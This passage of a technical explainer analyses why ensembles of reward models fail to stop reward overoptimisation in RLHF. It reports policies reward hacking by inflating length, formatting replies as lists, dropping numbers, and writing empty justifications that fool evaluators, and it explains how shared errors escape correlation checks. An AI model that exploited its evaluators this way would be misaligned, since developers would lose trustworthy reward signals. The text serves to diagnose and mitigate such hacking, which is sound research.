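An ensemble needs even less compute when its members share everything except the final layer. The shared part, or backbone, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and each member's final layer, or head, computes its own weighted sum of them. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a backbone of 1.3 billion parameters with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward.

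After RLHF, a policy trained on a reward model ensemble with a shared backbone scored about the same under a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as a policy trained on three separate reward models. Both avoided the decline seen when training on a single reward model. The separate models each needed three passes through the training data, nine in total, while the shared-backbone ensemble needed one. The ensemble also used less memory during RLHF because only one backbone had to be loaded.

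This result is surprising because heads that share a backbone have few ways to differ. If the backbone gives two responses the same features, no head can score them differently. Training on the same comparisons also makes the heads more alike. For fixed features, the comparison loss is a convex function of a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. Heads that start with different random weights stay different only in directions that the training comparisons don't cover.

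That may be enough to help under RLHF, where the policy produces responses unlike the training data. Heads could disagree on such responses even if they share nearly all their errors on familiar ones. But equal gold scores don't show that the three heads were as diverse as three separate models. The separate models may have been nearly as redundant as the heads, and the gold model, which belongs to the same OPT family, may also share their errors.

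The form of the ensemble may matter less than the base model, as it did in the *RewardUQ* comparison of uncertainty estimates.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Weight averaging takes a different approach to cost. It trains several reward models and then merges them into one, so that scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, do this in three steps:

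1. Start every reward model from the same fine-tuned language model, with a final layer that they train in advance.
2. Fine-tune the reward models separately, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). The runs can also start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning.
3. Average the parameters of the finished models, number by number.

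Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces nonsense, but it works here because the reward models stay close to one another. Let $\phi_i$ be the parameters of model $i$ and $\bar\phi$ their average. For small differences, a model's score is approximately

$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + \nabla r_{\bar\phi} \cdot (\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

where $\nabla r_{\bar\phi}$ describes how the score responds to small changes in the parameters. The differences $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ add up to zero, so averaging this equation over the models leaves $r_{\bar\phi}$ on the right. The merged model therefore gives roughly the mean of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues confirmed on new summaries that the two were about equally accurate, with a slight advantage for the merged model.

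In RLHF on summaries, merging more reward models delayed the collapse in quality. A policy trained on a merged model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The PaLM model that judged the summaries had also labelled the training comparisons, so any bias it had passed on to the reward models would have counted as quality.

Ramé and colleagues argue that merging also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores. Each run memorizes wrong labels differently, so averaging the parameters partly cancels the effects of memorization while keeping the features that all runs rely on. Averaging scores, they say, keeps the memorized mistakes. However, Coste and colleagues found that averaging scores helped most when labels were noisy. Both findings can hold if all the models in an ensemble reproduce the wrong labels on the examples they memorized but err differently on new responses.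 Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that every run learns, such as a preference for longer responses.

Weight averaging also limits how different the members can be. Ramé and colleagues explain that it depends on shared pretraining, and that models trained from scratch can't be merged this way even if they start with the same random weights. Merging therefore rules out members from separate pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be less redundant. In principle, a developer could use both methods by merging the reward models from each pretraining run and averaging the scores of the merged models. Scoring would then require only one model per pretraining run, however many were merged.

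## Why can an ensemble with low average correlation still be exploited?

The average correlation among reward models' errors is measured on a particular set of responses, and optimization can move a policy far from that set. To exploit the ensemble, the policy only has to reach one kind of response that every member overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found such responses even with pretrain ensembles, the less redundant of the two kinds they tested.

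### Reward hacks that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the outputs of policies after RLHF and identified five habits that were rare or much weaker in the starting policy. They measured each habit simply, for example by counting characters or using a text pattern to detect lists. They tracked these measures during training, both for a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and for policies trained on its individual members, which each had 770 million parameters.

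| Task | Change in the ensemble's policy | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Lists rose to about 50% of replies | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies are lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubled | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| News summaries | Length fell rapidly | None (labels on single examples) |
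| News summaries | Far fewer summaries contained numbers | None (labels on single examples) |

The news summaries are the easiest to explain, because a summary that gives no figures can't get the article's figures wrong. On the Reddit posts, the policy exaggerated a weak preference already in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because labelers chose them no more often than they rejected them.

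When policies were each trained on a single member, the share of lists reached about 50% for three of the five members. The other two members may have rewarded lists less, or their policies may not have discovered lists during training. If those two members did reward lists less, a more cautious aggregation rule than the mean might have helped, but Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only for the mean.

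Some of these habits may not have made the responses worse. Eisenstein and colleagues call them hacks mainly because the responses were so unlike anything in the preference data. The T5-XXL evaluator's score was still rising at the KL penalty where the Reddit summaries doubled in length. Either the longer summaries were better, or T5-XXL, which was trained on the same comparisons, had the same bias.

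### Similar errors far from the training data

Preference data constrain how reward models rank responses like those in the data. The models in an ensemble still disagree about responses that are close in quality, and averaging helps there. Far from the data, nothing in training corrects a model that extrapolates a trend too far, and models that have learned the same trend will all extrapolate it in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but were overconfident far from the training data.

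A small invented model shows how a minor shared bias becomes a large one. Let $f$ be the length of a response, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Each of five members overrates length by 0.3 per unit and also has an independent error $u_j$ with a variance of 1:

$$e_j = 0.3f + u_j$$

On the starting policy's responses, the shared part has a variance of 0.09, so the error correlation is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. Averaging the five members therefore reduces error variance as much as averaging 3.8 independent ones would. But if training raises the average of $f$ to 10, every member overrates the typical response by 3, while the independent errors give the ensemble's mean score a standard deviation of only 0.45.

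Measuring the correlation again on the new policy's responses would not reveal the problem. If their lengths still have a standard deviation of 1, the error correlation is still 0.08, because raising the errors by the same amount on every response does not change their correlation. The bias shows up only when old and new responses are in the same sample. In an equal mixture of the two, $f$ has a variance of 26 and the error correlation is 0.70.

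Eisenstein and colleagues observed that the correlation between reward models' scores fell during RLHF, but the models can still share hacks. Their study compared responses from the current policy with one another, and if all of those responses are long, a shared preference for length has little effect on their ranking.

Optimization can also make very rare responses common. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose one kind of response has a starting probability of one in a million, a true quality of −1 and a score of 1 from every member, while all other responses have a quality and a score of 0. The bad responses make up 2.2% of the optimal policy's output when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99.8% when $\lambda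 = 0.05$.

No ordinary sample from the starting policy would include this response, so it would not affect the measured correlation. Best-of-64 would encounter it on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. RLHF might miss it too, since a policy can't learn from a response it never produces. Length and format are easier to exploit because the policy can change them gradually, with a slightly higher score for each slightly longer answer.

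The example also shows that theoretical bounds offer limited reassurance. The bound in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* depends on how close the learned reward is to the true reward on the base model's responses. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.002, yet halving the KL penalty ruins the policy. Any bound of this kind must therefore become much weaker as the penalty shrinks.

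### Pairwise correlation does not determine joint failure

Even on a fixed set of responses, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members fail together. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong half the time. Each pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as independent models would be, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the rate at which all three are wrong can be 0, 1/8 or 1/4.

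To construct these cases, let models 1 and 2 make independent errors:

- If model 3 is wrong whenever exactly one of the others is wrong, all three are never wrong together.
- If model 3 is independent as well, all three are wrong on 1/8 of the questions.
- If model 3 is wrong whenever the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on 1/4 of the questions.

| | All-wrong rate 0 | All-wrong rate 1/8 | All-wrong rate 1/4 |
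|---|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One model wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Two models wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Majority wrong | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The models in the last row are never all wrong together, yet they give the worst majority vote. The all-wrong rate is therefore not enough to judge an ensemble either, because the kind of joint failure that matters depends on the aggregation rule. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does, while the median of three overrates it if any two members do.

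Chen also describes a more realistic pattern, in which every model gets some of the same questions wrong. Suppose all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, and on the rest each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The pairwise correlation is then only 0.17, and five models are equivalent to three independent ones. But all five are wrong on slightly more than 5% of questions, compared with 0.08% for five independent models of the same accuracy. Adding more models can't bring that rate below 5%.

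Errors can also be concentrated in part of an ensemble. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that when a vulnerable subgroup of judges fails together, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. This is probably because few pairs lie inside the subgroup. If three of ten judges are vulnerable, 3 of the 45 pairs are inside the subgroup and 21 have one judge inside and one outside. New errors shared by the subgroup raise the correlation of the 3 inside pairs but tend to lower the correlation of the 21 mixed pairs.

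### Chen's count of joint failures

Chen counted how often all the language models in a pool got the same question wrong, and compared that with the frequency predicted from the models' tetrachoric correlations, which assume normally distributed hidden variables.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 2.1% |
| MATH-Hard, more difficult problems | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | about 0.5% |
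| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | about 2.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 0 | – |

On MATH-500, using the full matrix of pairwise correlations instead of their average raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the basic prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was absent for two models, where pairwise data contain all the information, and widened steadily as Chen added more models.

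The 5.2% comes from only 17 questions, so its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of those questions may also have had a wrong answer key, or a correct answer in a form that the grading program rejected. Either fault would make every model appear to fail at once, and even a few would matter in so small a count. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader.

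Correlation was low on the programming and science questions, with mean phis of 0.27 and 0.25, but not on MATH-500, where the mean phi was 0.53. All the models failed on the same 7.9% of the programming problems, but there was no science question that they all failed. Part of this difference must come from the science questions being multiple choice, because at least one of 52 models is likely to guess the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models for free answers, all 18 failed on the same 10 of 79 questions.

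### What carries over from answers to scores

Chen's models were solving problems, whereas reward models give scores, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of how often reward models fail together. The underlying mathematics does carry over. Turn the three models from the example into reward models with an error of +1 wherever a model was wrong and −1 wherever it was right. In all three cases, the pairwise correlation is zero and the mean error has a variance of 1/3. Now let best-of-16 choose among responses of equal quality with independent draws of these errors:

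| Rate at which all members overrate a response | Largest possible mean error | Prompts on which best-of-16 finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Over 99.9% |
| 1/8 | 1 | 88% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 99% |

The three ensembles have the same average correlation and error variance, but search can gain three times as much from two of them as from the third.

Chen's upper limit on accuracy does not always apply to reward-model ensembles. A system that must output one of its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, but an ensemble that averages scores can pick the best response even when every member scores another one higher. Suppose response A is best. Member 1 scores responses A, B and C at 2, 3 and 0, and member 2 scores them at 2, 0 and 3. Member 1 scores B highest and member 2 scores C highest, but A has the highest mean.

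With only two responses, the limit does apply to the mean, the median and the minimum, because all three are higher for the worse response if every member scores it higher.

### What a low correlation does guarantee

The average correlation is still a valid measure of what averaging gains. When the reward models have equal error variances, it exactly determines the error variance of their mean on the responses where it was measured, which is why that variance is 1/3 in all three cases above.

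The variance also limits how often large errors can occur. If the mean error averages zero and has variance $v$, then for any positive $t$

$$P(\bar e \ge t) \le \frac{v}{v+t^2}$$

This is Cantelli's inequality, and it holds for every distribution with that variance. When all members overrate a response by at least $t$, so does their mean, so the inequality also bounds the probability of joint failure. With $v = 1/3$ and $t = 1$, the bound is 1/4, equal to the rate in the worst of the three cases.

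A low correlation therefore rules out frequent joint failures of a given size, but not rare ones. With five members, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, $v$ is 0.36. If the mean error is normal, it exceeds 3 on about three responses in ten million, but the inequality allows a rate of up to 3.8%. Best-of-64 would almost never find an error that large in the normal case, but it would find one on 92% of prompts if the true rate were 3.8% and the responses were independent.

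For this reason, the search bound of Afrin and Shihab assumes thin tails rather than relying on variance alone. In best-of-n with a modest n, the candidates come from the same policy on which the developer measured the correlation, so the measurement is more reliable there than under RLHF.

### How to check for shared failures

One check is to measure the correlation between the members' errors, not just their scores, again after optimization, on a sample that mixes responses from the starting and optimized policies to the same prompts. In the length example, the correlation was 0.08 on responses from either policy alone and 0.70 on the mixture. The errors must be measured against an anchor that was not trained on the members' preference data.

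Developers can also test for biases they already suspect. Tracking length, lists and copying during training takes very little compute, and comparing the results with preferred and rejected responses shows whether the data support the change. More directly, a developer can turn a paragraph into a list without changing its content and see whether every member's score rises. Afrin and Shihab cite evaluator stress tests by Akter and colleagues that use controlled changes to separate sensitivity to exploitable features from improvements in content. Such tests cover only the biases that someone thought to include, so it is still worth reading some of the optimized responses.

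The developer can also define a joint failure, such as every member preferring a response that the anchor rates clearly worse, and count the prompts on which it occurs. Chen uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence interval for a rate from the number of events and the number of trials. Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence. Zero failures in 130 questions is still consistent with a rate of nearly 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

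Such counts show considerable shared error among language-model judges. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. These counts show how often a unanimous panel is wrong, which a developer needs to know. But both studies compare them only with what independence would produce, so they don't show whether pairwise correlations would have predicted them.

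*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes and to choose a voting rule. In its tests on eight new datasets, with 100 human labels for each, the method for choosing a rule selected a plain majority vote every time. The labels may therefore be more useful for finding shared mistakes than for finding a voting rule that corrects them.

The remaining option is to add a different kind of signal, such as an exact checker. The best evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, in which averaging four evaluators from different model families failed to prevent reward hacking. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty justifications, such as that its answer was the only logical conclusion. A separate experiment used a single evaluator and put the correct answer in its prompt for a fraction of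 the mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when the evaluator had the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had the answers to 1%.

The form of the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Raising that probability from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the reward, while a drop from 95% to 0.1% lowers it by 6.9. A trick that gains a little on most problems can therefore lose more than it gains if it fails badly on one problem in a hundred. A reward with a fixed range might require more known answers. The experiment didn't combine known answers with an ensemble, and many tasks have no exact answer to reveal.

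Models of different types can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. One decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. A developer should count how often a new scorer and the existing ones are wrong together before relying on it to catch their mistakes.

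Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that measure how far a response lies from the preference data, instead of relying only on disagreement between members. Such a method could flag a reply that is far longer than anything the labelers saw, even if every member scores it highly. It would also flag good responses that are unfamiliar, so a developer would do better to send flagged responses to people or an exact checker than to penalize them automatically.
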